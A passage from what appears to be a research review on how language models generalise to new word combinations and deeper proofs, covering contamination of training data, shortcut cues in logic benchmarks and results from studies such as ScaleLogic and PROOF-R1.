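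One possible explanation is that long pretraining fits a network closely to its existing embeddings. A new embedding may then work in the role where fine-tuning used it but fail in others. If so, the new-entry test understates T5's ability to compose, while testing with the original words overstates it. Kim and colleagues consider strings the fairer comparison with experiments on people. They recommend new entries for more specific questions, such as whether a model's rules are independent of how it represents words.

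Neither replacement controls exposure to structures. To make the nested phrases in COGS new to T5, someone would have to remove every sentence with three or more nested prepositional phrases from its pretraining text. But exposure to a structure does not guarantee success. Web text surely contains many subjects like "the cake on the table", yet with the original words, T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters scored at most 5.3% on the structural items, compared with between 83% and 97% on the word-role pairs.

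### Made-up words and later models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The similar drop that Sun and colleagues found was also in older models, T5 and BART.

The closest newer result is from *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), whose problems describe where things lie relative to each other and ask for the direction from one to another. One version replaces words such as "left" and "above" with made-up ones, which the model has to learn from worked examples in the prompt. Language models struggled with the made-up words and with longer chains of steps, but coped better with other changes in wording.

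McPheat and colleagues use made-up directions to test systematicity, but a model may also fail because it has trouble learning or using the new words. One-step problems can measure that difficulty because they leave almost nothing to combine. To interpret a low score on longer problems with the same words, we need the one-step score as a baseline, just as Kim and colleagues needed their control test.

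The form of the replacement also matters, and its effect varies between models. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models on logic problems with made-up words. Switching to other made-up words had little effect, but switching to labels such as "x2435" lowered accuracy significantly. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT did better with labels such as "r1" than with random strings of letters. The Qwen models had been fine-tuned on made-up words and ChatGPT had not, which may explain the difference.

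*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses made-up words in all three of its experiments so that a model can't succeed by remembering how people use them. A failure could come from the made-up word, the combination or both, so success with these words is easier to interpret than failure.

### Pretraining without English

If exposure to the test words explained the whole benefit of pretraining, a model pretrained on material without those words should gain nothing on an English test. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, compared several kinds of pretraining on SCAN and COGS. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one group of rows for networks of about 74 million parameters and another for networks of about 220 million.

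| Pretraining | SCAN, average of seven splits | SCAN "jump" split | COGS generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller network:** none | 59.4 | 2.9 | 62.7 |
| German-to-French translation | 70.6 | 62.7 | 83.4 |
| **Larger network:** none | 43.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Mostly English web text | 65.2 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1 | 9.7 | 83.4 |
| Mostly program code | 66.4 | 5.2 | 82.6 |
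| Protein sequences | 32.5 | 0.0 | 16.1 |

Pretraining on German and French text, on a mixture of languages, or on program code helped on COGS about as much as pretraining on English. The German-to-French model is the best evidence that the gain doesn't require seeing the test words during pretraining. The multilingual and code models are weaker evidence because the multilingual training data included some English and the code training data included some natural language.

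The SCAN average hides a large difference between models on the "jump" split, which depends on a single English word. The English model scored 93.6% on this split, while the multilingual and code models scored below 10%. We'd expect this if knowing the word "jump" helps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the German-to-French model scored 62.7%.

All the successful models scored between 82% and 84% on COGS, just below the 86% a model would get by answering only the word-role pairs correctly, so they probably improved almost entirely on those pairs. The same pattern appears in other models. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), earlier work with models of comparable size found nearly 90% accuracy on the word-role pairs and nearly 0% on the structural items.

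In tests by Kim and colleagues, pretraining raised T5-base's score from 43.9% to 83.3%, a gain of 39 points. Replacing the reserved words with strings removed 14 to 19 of those points, so roughly a third to a half of the gain depended on familiar words. Because the rest of the gain remained, pretraining must also have taught T5 something more general, perhaps how to treat an unfamiliar string as a noun.

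The estimate depends on a weak baseline. Large networks do badly when trained on a small dataset alone, and Orhan's 3-billion-parameter network averaged only 3.3% on SCAN without pretraining. Part of the apparent gain may occur because pretraining makes a large network easier to train.

Orhan took the low scores after protein pretraining as a sign that pretraining data must resemble the task to some degree. But the protein models had a different vocabulary, so he had to replace it and learn all the embeddings during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues later found that new embeddings can sharply lower a pretrained model's score, so the change of vocabulary may partly explain the low scores.

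### Seen and unseen pairs in CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well a caption fits an image. To choose between "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", it has to attach each colour to the right object, which researchers call binding. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices depend on CLIP having seen the particular pairs before.

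Researchers built synthetic tests in which the model had seen all, some or none of the bindings in training. Across nine versions of CLIP, accuracy fell steadily from the fully seen to the fully unseen tests. Because the researchers chose which bindings to withhold, this is better evidence than a comparison of common and rare pairs in existing data.

For real photographs, they measured overlap with COCO, a collection of captioned images that stood in for the data used to improve CLIP's binding. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the CLIP variants that did best on composition were all fine-tuned on COCO, and that several of the benchmarks take their images from COCO or Visual Genome, another image collection.

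In the ARO VG-A benchmark, the wrong caption swaps the attributes in the right one. Peng and colleagues found that 79.8% of the attribute-object pairs in the right captions also occurred in COCO, compared with 41.8% of those in the wrong captions. A model could therefore often succeed by choosing the caption with the more familiar pairs, without checking which object has which attribute. Only 1.2% of the test items had no overlap with COCO.

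The ranking of the models changed when the researchers kept only the items where all or none of the bindings overlapped. The drop from seen to unseen bindings also appeared on two other benchmarks, though with more noise. COCO is only a proxy for CLIP's original training set, which is far larger and may well contain pairs that are absent from COCO.

The drop doesn't mean that this type of model can't learn binding. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes and varied the share of possible objects in training from 10% to 90%. As the share grew, accuracy on scenes made entirely of unseen objects rose from near that of a model that ignores binding to almost perfect. As in the experiments with SCAN and strings, training coverage strongly affected performance on new combinations.

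### What an open corpus can settle

Researchers with access to the pretraining data can search it for the test combinations and build a split around those that are missing. *CREPE* (2023) did this for vision-language models, using three public collections of captioned images. For each collection, it separates combinations that occurred, new combinations of parts that all occurred, and combinations with a part that never occurred. The same question can therefore fall into different groups for models trained on different data.

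Searching for exact matches misses training items that look different from a test item but require the same solution, or a more general one. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for these semantic duplicates. Semantic duplication is close to composition equivalence, except that the duplicates may be anywhere in a very large corpus.

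Researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were semantic duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Standard filters missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

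They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the reinforcement learning data, an error Olmo's developers have since fixed. An audit of the steps a puzzle requires, such as the one by Juran and colleagues, can't reveal that a model has already trained on the puzzle.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. They included these at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even though the training data contained no duplicates of those problems. On a random split of MuSR, this gain would count as generalisation. In a separate experiment, training on text that was only similar to MuSR barely changed accuracy.

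Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because it mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. This is uncertain for MuSR, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on the comparison benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%. When a model scores this close to chance, its reasoning may improve without raising its score.

A search of the training data shows that something was available to the model, but not that the model learned from it. To establish cause, researchers have to change the pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. Most of the problems used one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo. The researchers varied how many used a second kind, and limited those to the simplest problems, which had two operations.

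All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, half of it on the second kind of story and with up to 20 operations. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second kind if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but with 1% they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Someone who examined only the reinforcement learning data would see no difference between these models. Even 1% is a lot of practice, about 100 million tokens if the share refers to tokens. The threshold may differ for larger models and ordinary text.

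### What remains unknown for closed models

Developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. For example, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on program outputs and inferred from its low starting accuracy that it had not already been trained on the task.

Dates offer an indirect way to check exposure, because a word coined after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words. On words collected from the web, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% for those from 2020 and 26% for those from 2026. Among words from before the cut-off, the number of mentions in a separate collection of text also predicted accuracy, but *KoAGE* warns that this is not a direct measure of pretraining exposure. A word's date also doesn't show how old the structures around it are.

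Another method is to check how a model's tokeniser divides the text. Tokenisers usually keep common sequences of letters whole and split rare ones into small pieces, so text that produces many short pieces probably resembles little of the training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) proposes this as a simple way to estimate exposure for closed models. The method can flag an odd string like "dvalcxw", but not a new arrangement of ordinary words, which most tests of composition use.

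Researchers can also disguise test items that a model may have seen in pretraining. *Think Fast* (2026) describes LingOly-TOO as a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a language's grammar from examples. Experts alter the language so that it looks new but the reasoning stays the same, which removes the advantage of knowing the original language. However, no disguise can rule out that a model has practised the same type of puzzle.

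### Asking for the rules

A pretrained model may already have seen the combinations that a split reserves for the test. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, and propose removing the split. They show the model the whole dataset and ask it for a program that generates the dataset.

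In one task, an input of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells, so there are 16 possible inputs. A model that has understood the pattern can write a short program with one entry for each value of each letter, but a model that hasn't understood it can still list all 16 inputs with their grids.

The researchers convert each program into a table of correspondences and count the input and output values in it. The compact solution has eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × 5 = 40. The full list has 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, for a size of 16 × 20 = 320. Every input that the program gets wrong adds another 20. The score is

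C = 100 × (320 − size) ÷ 280

with sizes below 40 counted as 40 and sizes above 320 counted as 320. A program with a table of size 60 and two errors has a total size of 100 and scores 79.

o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 57.1 when each letter controlled a square block, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for randomly placed cells. The examples contain enough information to work out the rule in all four cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because a model reads the grid as text, in which the cells of a row are next to each other. GPT-4o scored zero in all four cases, usually writing short programs that got almost every input wrong. These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

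Weak programming skills don't seem to explain the failures. When given the rules in words, the four models the researchers checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. But a low score doesn't prove a model missed the pattern, because a program that lists all 16 cases also reproduces the data perfectly.

Xu and colleagues also compared models' ability to write rules with their ability to apply them. They showed models eight of the 16 examples and asked for the grid of a new input. The table gives the rule score first, then the accuracy on new inputs in percent.

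| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 64.5 / 100 | 1.9 / 86.7 | 0.0 / 53.3 |
| QwQ-Plus | 44.0 / 70.0 | 2.9 / 10.0 | 23.3 / 10.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 46.7 / 100 | 0.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 completed most of the new block grids but almost never wrote a compact rule for them. On columns, QwQ-Plus had the best rule score of the three models but got only 10% of the new grids right. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two measures, and they acknowledge that a written rule may not reflect how a model produces its answers. The comparison can't establish that the abilities are separate, because it covers only four models and they saw different numbers of examples in the two tasks. But it does mean a good rule score can't replace a test of whether the model applies the rule.

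The researchers generated the grids at random, so a model is unlikely to have seen the particular combinations of letters and cells in pretraining. The same protection applies to their test with new inputs, which does hold examples back, so it is not clear that dropping the split is what protects this task from leakage.

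## Tests on proofs deeper than the examples

Researchers who can't control a model's pretraining can still choose the examples from which it learns a task, then test it on proofs that need more steps than any of those examples. Some early results looked very good. In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained PRobr on questions that need at most one inference. It then answered 97.7% of questions correctly on a test set with questions that need up to five.

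### What the 97.7% contained

PRobr uses RoBERTa, an early pretrained Transformer, to read a list of facts and rules in simple English. It estimates which of them belong in the proof and how they connect, then uses this estimate to answer "true" or "false". Anything that can't be proved counts as false.

The test set has 20,192 questions, and 9,448 of them, or 47%, are deeper than depth 1. The table shows results for versions of PRobr trained up to different depths and tested on the same questions. A proof counts as correct only if it matches the recorded proof exactly.

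| Deepest training questions | Share of the test beyond that depth | Answers right | Proofs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 47% | 97.7% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 32% | 99.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 99.9% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.8% |

A model that solved every question up to depth 1 and guessed the rest would score about 77%. Two older systems with the same training scored 63.5% and 73.7%, so their scores are no evidence that they could solve deeper questions. PRobr clearly did better, getting about 95% of the deeper questions right even if all its errors were on them.

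The proofs from the version trained to depth 1 were much worse. If it wrote shallow proofs as well as the version trained to depth 5, it got only about 27% of the deeper proofs right, compared with 80% for the other version. Exact matching is strict, because a question can have several valid proofs, and training on deep questions also teaches a model which one the dataset records. But this would have to explain a gap of about 53 percentage points.

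The scores don't show whether PRobr worked out the right answers but couldn't write out long proofs, or learned a cue at depth 1 that still gave the right answer at depth 5. Similar data contain such cues: the word "not" in the hypothesis was enough to answer most of the ProofWriter items that Juran and colleagues checked.

The same gap appeared without any increase in depth. Sun and colleagues trained PRobr on a tenth of the texts in the depth-5 training set and tested it on problems about birds and electric circuits. It got 99.9% of the answers right but only 55.4% of the proofs.

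Several questions in the depth-5 data share the same facts and rules, so a question that needs a deeper proof does not necessarily come with a longer text. Text length is therefore a less likely explanation for the fall in proof accuracy. The design did not control for answer cues or for the shape of the proofs.

### How small errors add up

A low score on deep proofs can also mislead. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole proof wrong. Its chance of completing an n-step proof correctly is 0.98^n, which is 96% for two steps, 90% for five, 82% for ten and 67% for 20. Accuracy falls by almost a third from two-step to 20-step proofs, although the model is equally reliable at every step.

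A model that gets a third of its long proofs wrong is unreliable, whatever the cause, but that score is poor evidence that the model can't combine steps it knows.

The measured fall in accuracy depends on whether a test scores the whole proof or only the final answer. If the question is true or false, and the model guesses correctly half the time after an error, its accuracy at 20 steps is 67% for the proof and 83% for the answer alone.

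A researcher can estimate the error rate per step on short proofs and use it to predict accuracy on long ones. If a model with 98% accuracy per step on short proofs completes only 30% of 20-step proofs, its accuracy per step must have dropped to about 94%. Something in the long proofs, such as the longer text or an unfamiliar proof shape, has then made the individual steps harder.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because errors are often not independent. A model that misreads a rule may misapply it several times in one proof, while a model that checks its work may correct a mistake before it affects the result. A more informative test is to add deep examples to the shallow ones and see whether the model then does better on the same deep problems.

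### Deeper, wider and mixed proofs

Saparov, Pang and colleagues made this comparison with examples in a prompt in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM (540 billion parameters), LLaMA (65 billion) and FLAN-T5 (11 billion), which are all now several generations old.

The prompt contained eight worked proofs, or four in the tests of depth and width. The model then had to prove a new statement. A program translated each sentence of its proof into logic and checked that it followed, so a lucky guess did not count. The problems used made-up words such as "wumpus" so that knowledge about real animals or people would not help.

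Earlier tests had mostly used only the rule in the first row of this table. Saparov and colleagues used six.

| Rule | Example in ordinary words |
|---|---|
| Apply a general statement | Ada is a nurse. Nurses are trained. So Ada is trained. |
| Join with "and" | Ada is tall. Ada is kind. So Ada is tall and kind. |
| Split an "and" | Ada is tall and kind. So Ada is kind. |
| Add an "or" | Ada is tall. So Ada is tall or rich. |
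| Proof by cases | Ada is a nurse or a guard. Nurses work nights, and so do guards. So Ada works nights. |
| Proof by contradiction | Ada isn't tired. If she were a pilot, she would be tired. So she isn't a pilot. |

They made the test proofs harder than the examples in three ways:

- **Depth.** The example proofs have two levels. For instance, Ada is a nurse, so she is trained, so she is busy. The test proofs continue in the same way for up to five levels.
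- **Width.** The examples join or split two statements at a time, as in "Ada is tall and kind". The test proofs do so with up to five, as in "Ada is tall, kind, rich, calm and old".
- **Composition.** Each example uses one rule, and the test proof uses several. It might show that Ada is trained because she is a nurse, show by contradiction that she isn't a pilot, and conclude that she is trained and isn't a pilot.

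For each kind of test problem, the researchers also ran a comparison in which the examples were as deep, as wide or as mixed as the test. Both conditions used the same kind of test problem, so the problems' length, distractors and proof shape can't explain a difference in results. Prompt length could still differ, because deeper examples take more words.

Accuracy fell as the test proofs grew deeper, but it mostly fell even when the examples were as deep as the test proofs. Saparov and colleagues attribute the decline to deeper proofs being harder in themselves, with one exception, in which GPT-3.5 stayed accurate when the examples matched the test and became less accurate when they did not. They conclude overall that the models have difficulty generalising to longer proofs. The comparison supports a narrower claim, since deep examples usually did not prevent the decline.

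Results for width depended on the rule. The models split longer "and" statements fairly well, perhaps because ordinary text contains many long lists. Only GPT-3.5 could join more statements than it had seen joined in the examples.

The models did better on composition than the researchers had expected from earlier work. The researchers tested proofs at least two levels deep with two, three or four kinds of rule, and proofs at least four levels deep with three kinds. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and problem type, separate examples of each rule worked about as well as examples of mixed proofs. PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the separate examples. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had difficulty with proofs that used four kinds of rule.

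A small difference between conditions isn't always evidence of generalisation, because a model that fails in both also shows little difference. FLAN-T5 could use only two of the six rules reasonably well even with matching examples. Each condition also had only 100 problems, so when accuracy is near 50%, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

One of GPT-3.5's errors shows why checking the steps matters. The problem asked for a proof that Polly is not a "lempus". According to the premises, anything with three properties that Polly has is not a "lorpus", and reaching the goal from there required a proof by contradiction. GPT-3.5 instead wrote that anything with those properties is not a "lempus". Its last line was the statement it had to prove, so checking only the conclusion would have missed the error.

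The examples can also teach a shortcut that fails on the test. In another experiment, the researchers removed the distractors from the examples but left them in the test problems. Every premise in an example then belonged in the proof, so a model could write a good proof by copying the premises in order. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned this shortcut for some rules. In one case it wrote 13 sentences, many of them irrelevant, where the expected proof had five. But removing the distractors made little difference for most rules and models.

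### When depth reveals the answer

A model that only has to classify statements as provable or unprovable may be able to use a problem's depth as a cue. Depth is the number of rounds of inference needed to reach a provable statement, but for an unprovable one it has to mean how far a solver can go before stopping, which depends on where the solver starts.

Suppose the only fact is a, the rules are a→b, e→f and f→g, and the question is whether g is provable. A solver working backwards from g reaches f, then e, and can go no further, so the problem has a backward depth of two. Its forward depth is one, because a solver starting from a can derive only b.

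Vompa and Tammet (2026) point out in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that earlier datasets balanced unprovable problems by backward depth. In randomly generated problems, this left most unprovable ones with a shallow forward depth. A model could then learn that a problem is usually provable if inference continues for many rounds. This cue works better on deeper problems, so a model could use it to score well on the items meant to be hardest.

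They removed the cue by balancing provable and unprovable problems at each forward depth. The training set had 50,000 of each at every depth from 0 to 6. The test set went up to depth 12 and was balanced in the same way.

Other cues remained, such as the number of rules, so they also created pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. For example, they replaced a rule that the proof needed with a useless one that had the same conclusion. In problems from the labels-first sampler described earlier, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer dropped from 0.42 to almost zero. In problems from the rules-first sampler, however, the correlation between the number of rules that conclude the queried statement and the answer fell only from 0.49 to 0.13. A Transformer might also learn to recognise the altered problems and use the old cues on the rest.

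### Deeper problems and larger problems

Vompa and Tammet trained small Transformers from scratch (the standard model had eight layers and about 2 million parameters), so they knew the depth of every problem the models had trained on. They varied depth and problem size separately, so a test problem could exceed the training problems in one without exceeding them in the other. Training problems used up to 30 different statements, while some test problems used up to 60, with proportionally more facts and rules.

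The table shows by how many percentage points two changes to the training raised the accuracy of direct answers. In "also learns written steps", the model learned from the intermediate steps as well as the answers, but still answered the test questions directly. "Near-identical pairs" adds the problems described above to that training. The models trained on rules-first problems and were tested on labels-first ones.

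| Change to the training | Up to 30 statements, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 statements, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 statements, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 statements, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also learns written steps | 18.9 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| Near-identical pairs | 7.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Learning the written steps helped the models nearly as much on larger problems, which had more facts and rules, as on problems of familiar size. It helped much less on deeper problems, which needed more rounds of inference. A test that made problems larger and deeper at the same time would not have shown this difference.

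The benefit of the near-identical pairs did not shrink with depth. We'd expect this if models trained without the pairs relied partly on cues, though the pairs also doubled the training data. Vompa and Tammet report that the pairs generally helped even when they controlled for the amount of training.

Adding layers, up to 128, made direct answers about as accurate as answers with written steps on problems within the training depth of 6. On deeper problems, models still needed to write out the steps.

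### Same depth, different shape

Depth also doesn't measure how many premises each step needs. A proof in which every rule has one premise is a chain. If every rule has three, the solver has to establish three statements before it can take the next step, and each may need its own proof.

Vompa and Tammet tested models on problems of depth 5 with different numbers of premises per rule. All the models had trained on rules-first problems with one to three premises per rule, at depths up to 6. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers in percent, where guessing gives 50. The last column covers depth-5 problems from the labels-first sampler.

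| Layers in the model | One premise per rule | Two | Three | Labels-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 69 |

Every test in the table used proof depths familiar from training. At depth 5, the same four-layer model scored from 65% to 92% depending on the number of premises, so a result reported only by depth could fall anywhere in that range. The eight-layer model handled all of these problems well but dropped to 69% on labels-first problems, even though their rules had fewer premises on average than the training rules.

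One reason may be that a model can join neighbouring implications, as in the chain with 42 proofs, and then join the results. Each round doubles the number of implications that a single step covers, so a chain of eight takes three rounds instead of eight. This becomes impractical for rules with several premises, because combining two such rules gives a rule with more premises, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

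Measurements inside the eight-layer models fit this account. Vompa and Tammet checked which answer each layer's activity favoured. With one premise per rule, the right answer had usually emerged after about as many layers as doubling would need. With three premises, it emerged only when the number of layers matched the proof's depth. They don't claim that the models carry out either method exactly, and they think a model may mix the two.

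Holding out deeper proofs is a weak test for plain chains if a model can double the number of steps it has combined in each round of computation. Such a model needs three rounds for a chain of depth 5 and also three for depth 8, so the deeper proof adds three steps but no extra rounds. When rules have three premises, going from depth 5 to depth 8 may take three more rounds.

### Depth and the richness of the logic

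A test can also hold depth fixed while changing which logical words the problems use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, built a problem generator called ScaleLogic to do this. Each problem lists facts and rules and offers four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows.

The generator first builds a proof of the chosen depth for each of the four conclusions. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing a fact or rule or, in logics with "not", sometimes by reversing part of one. Every step introduces new made-up words, so each conclusion has only one derivation from the premises, and the distractors can't create another. This avoids the problem in which a distractor shortens a proof without changing its label. (A solver may still be able to combine the same premises in a different order.)

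The design also limits answer cues. All four conclusions have proofs of similar size, the break can be anywhere in the proof, and the generator shuffles the facts and the options. A model can still beat chance by following each proof only part of the way. If the proofs are plain chains and the model traces each one halfway back from its conclusion, it will find about half of the breaks and score 47% by guessing among the remaining options, compared with 25% from guessing among all four. To score 90% this way, it would have to trace about 93% of each chain. A score of 40% or 50% could therefore come from much shallower reasoning than the problem requires, while a score above 90% is hard to get without following nearly the whole proof.

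Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, with a reward for each right answer. For each target depth D, they mixed problems of depths 1 to D and counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems from the same mixture. The number of steps T followed

T = a × D^γ

where a is a constant and the exponent γ depends on the logic. Each row of the table adds something to the logic in the row above.

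| Logic | Exponent γ | Extra training when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "If ... then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| With statements about everyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The new problems were no deeper than the training problems, so these figures measure how hard it is to learn a given depth from examples of that depth, not generalisation to new depths.

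Proof depth is a poor guide to difficulty unless the logic is also specified. The model needed 80 training steps to learn plain if-then problems of depth 96, which had prompts of about 3,000 tokens. It needed 98 steps to learn problems of depth 8 in the richest logic, even though their proofs were shallower and their prompts were shorter, at 744 tokens.

Wang and colleagues checked several other explanations for the differences between logics. To test whether the extra words were responsible, they rewrote plain if-then rules in a more complicated form, such as "if Alice is kind and True, then Alice is calm or False". The exponent hardly changed. Using two people in a problem instead of one also made no difference. But the researchers could not hold the shape of the proof fixed. Once rules contain "and", a step can have two premises that each need a proof, so proofs in a richer logic also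 have more branches.

### Three times the training depth

In a separate experiment using the richest logic, Wang and colleagues tested models on problems deeper than any the models had trained on. Models trained on deeper problems stayed accurate over a wider range of depths. The accuracy of the two models trained on the deepest problems, up to depths 12 and 14, approached chance at about three times the maximum training depth.

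This test allowed the model answers of up to 32,768 tokens, raised from 8,192. Under the lower limit, many answers to deep problems would have been cut off, making the model look less capable than it was.

Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't easily explain the collapse. Suppose a model trained up to depth 14 has a 2% chance of making an error at each level, and guesses among the four options after an error. It would average 90% on depths 1 to 14, which was the target in training. At depth 42 it would still score 57%, but the actual models were close to 25% by that depth.

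This calculation treats each level as one step, but proofs in the richest logic can branch, so a proof three times as deep may have more than three times as many steps. The collapse could therefore come from extra steps at each level, more frequent errors in long answers, or a real limit on how far ahead the model can plan. Accuracy by depth isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Finding where the first wrong step occurs would help, as it did with the database programs that Bogin and colleagues studied.

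Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness of language models in long reasoning isn't fundamental to their design and that better training could overcome it. The range grew steadily, which supports this conclusion over the depths they tested. But in the richest logic those training depths went only up to 14, most experiments used one small model, and every model still failed at some depth.

The meaning of "training depth" is also uncertain here, because Qwen3-4B had learned a great deal before the reinforcement learning began. It already did so well on plain if-then problems with fewer than 16 levels that the researchers started at 16. "Three times the training depth" therefore refers only to the depth of the reinforcement learning problems, and nobody outside the company that made the model knows how deep its earlier examples were.

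Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by generating the pretraining data themselves, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did for their arithmetic stories. But their reinforcement learning included problems as long as the 20-operation test problems, so the models' success on the test isn't evidence about depths they never saw.

### What newer models do

Newer models can solve problems at depth 5, the deepest that Saparov and colleagues tested, fairly easily when they can write out their reasoning. Vompa and Tammet gave several open models with about 30 billion parameters one worked example and then problems up to depth 6. Qwen3-30B, from 2025, got more than 90% right at every depth, on both rules-first and labels-first problems.

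When the same models had to answer directly, without writing out steps, their accuracy on labels-first problems from depth 2 onwards was about 50%, the same as guessing. These results alone would suggest that the models can barely combine two inferences, even though Qwen3-30B seems to combine six reliably when it writes out its steps.

Wang and colleagues also ran six frontier models on ScaleLogic without training them on it, and all six became substantially less accurate at large depths. But models differ a good deal. In the audit by Juran and colleagues, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell steeply as the number of mandatory steps rose, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on the same problems.

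The training data of most leading models isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these problems are deeper than the ones in training. They can use the test to find the depth at which one of these models starts to fail, but not to show whether it has generalised beyond its training data.

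## Tests with held-out rules and problem families

A proof can be deeper than every training example and still use only familiar rules. Other tests withhold a rule, or every problem from one generator, and measure whether training on the remaining material improves performance on what was withheld. Recent tests of this kind start from a pretrained model, so researchers can withhold a rule only from a later stage of training. To interpret the result, we need to know what the model could do before that stage.

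### Seven rules that training left out

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROOF-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that checks a model's proofs step by step. The model receives the premises in English and in logical notation. For each step of its proof, it must list the statements it relies on, give one conclusion and name the rule that connects them.

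A program then scores the step. A valid step that follows its named rule and adds something new earns 1 point. A valid step that doesn't follow its named rule or adds nothing new earns 0.3, a well-formed but invalid step earns 0.1, and a malformed step earns nothing. Credit for a right final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on ProverQA. ProverQA's harder problems often include premises that the answer doesn't need. Its proofs use eight inference rules, only one of which deals with quantifiers (words like "everyone" and "someone"). That rule applies a general statement to a named individual.

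The researchers then tested the model on 51 problems from FOLIO, the human-written logic dataset, where proofs can use seven more families of quantifier rules. This table lists four of these seven families.

| Rule family missing from training | Example in ordinary words |
|---|---|
| Universal implication chaining | All nurses are trained. Everyone who is trained is paid. So all nurses are paid. |
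| Existential introduction | Ada is a nurse. So someone is a nurse. |
| Existential implication elimination | Someone is a nurse. All nurses are trained. So someone is trained. |
| Quantifier negation | Not everyone is trained. So someone isn't trained. |

The other three families combine or take apart statements like these.

A model can sometimes replace a withheld rule with a combination of rules it knows, as in the earlier example of the closed shop. It cannot do this for a rule like existential introduction, because none of the eight training rules leads from "Ada is a nurse" to "someone is a nurse". If we count only the rules in ProverQA as known, the test therefore requires new rules, not just new combinations of known ones.

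### Valid steps and correctly named rules

Zhang and colleagues report two rates for the steps in a model's proofs:

Formal verification rate = valid steps ÷ steps checked for validity

Rule verification rate = steps that correctly apply the rule they name ÷ steps checked against their rule

A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it cites are true. Suppose a model writes that Ada isn't a nurse, because all nurses are trained and she isn't. This step is valid, but it fails the rule check if the model names the rule as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". A step also fails if it relies on an earlier step that the program rejected.

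The table gives both rates on FOLIO in percent. The fine-tuned version of the model learned to imitate checked proofs from ProverQA.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Valid steps, trained rules | Valid steps, new rules | Rule applied correctly, trained rules | Rule applied correctly, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 63.2 | 39.7 | 34.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 62.0 | 67.5 | 39.8 | 45.7 |
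| PROOF-R1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 63.1 |

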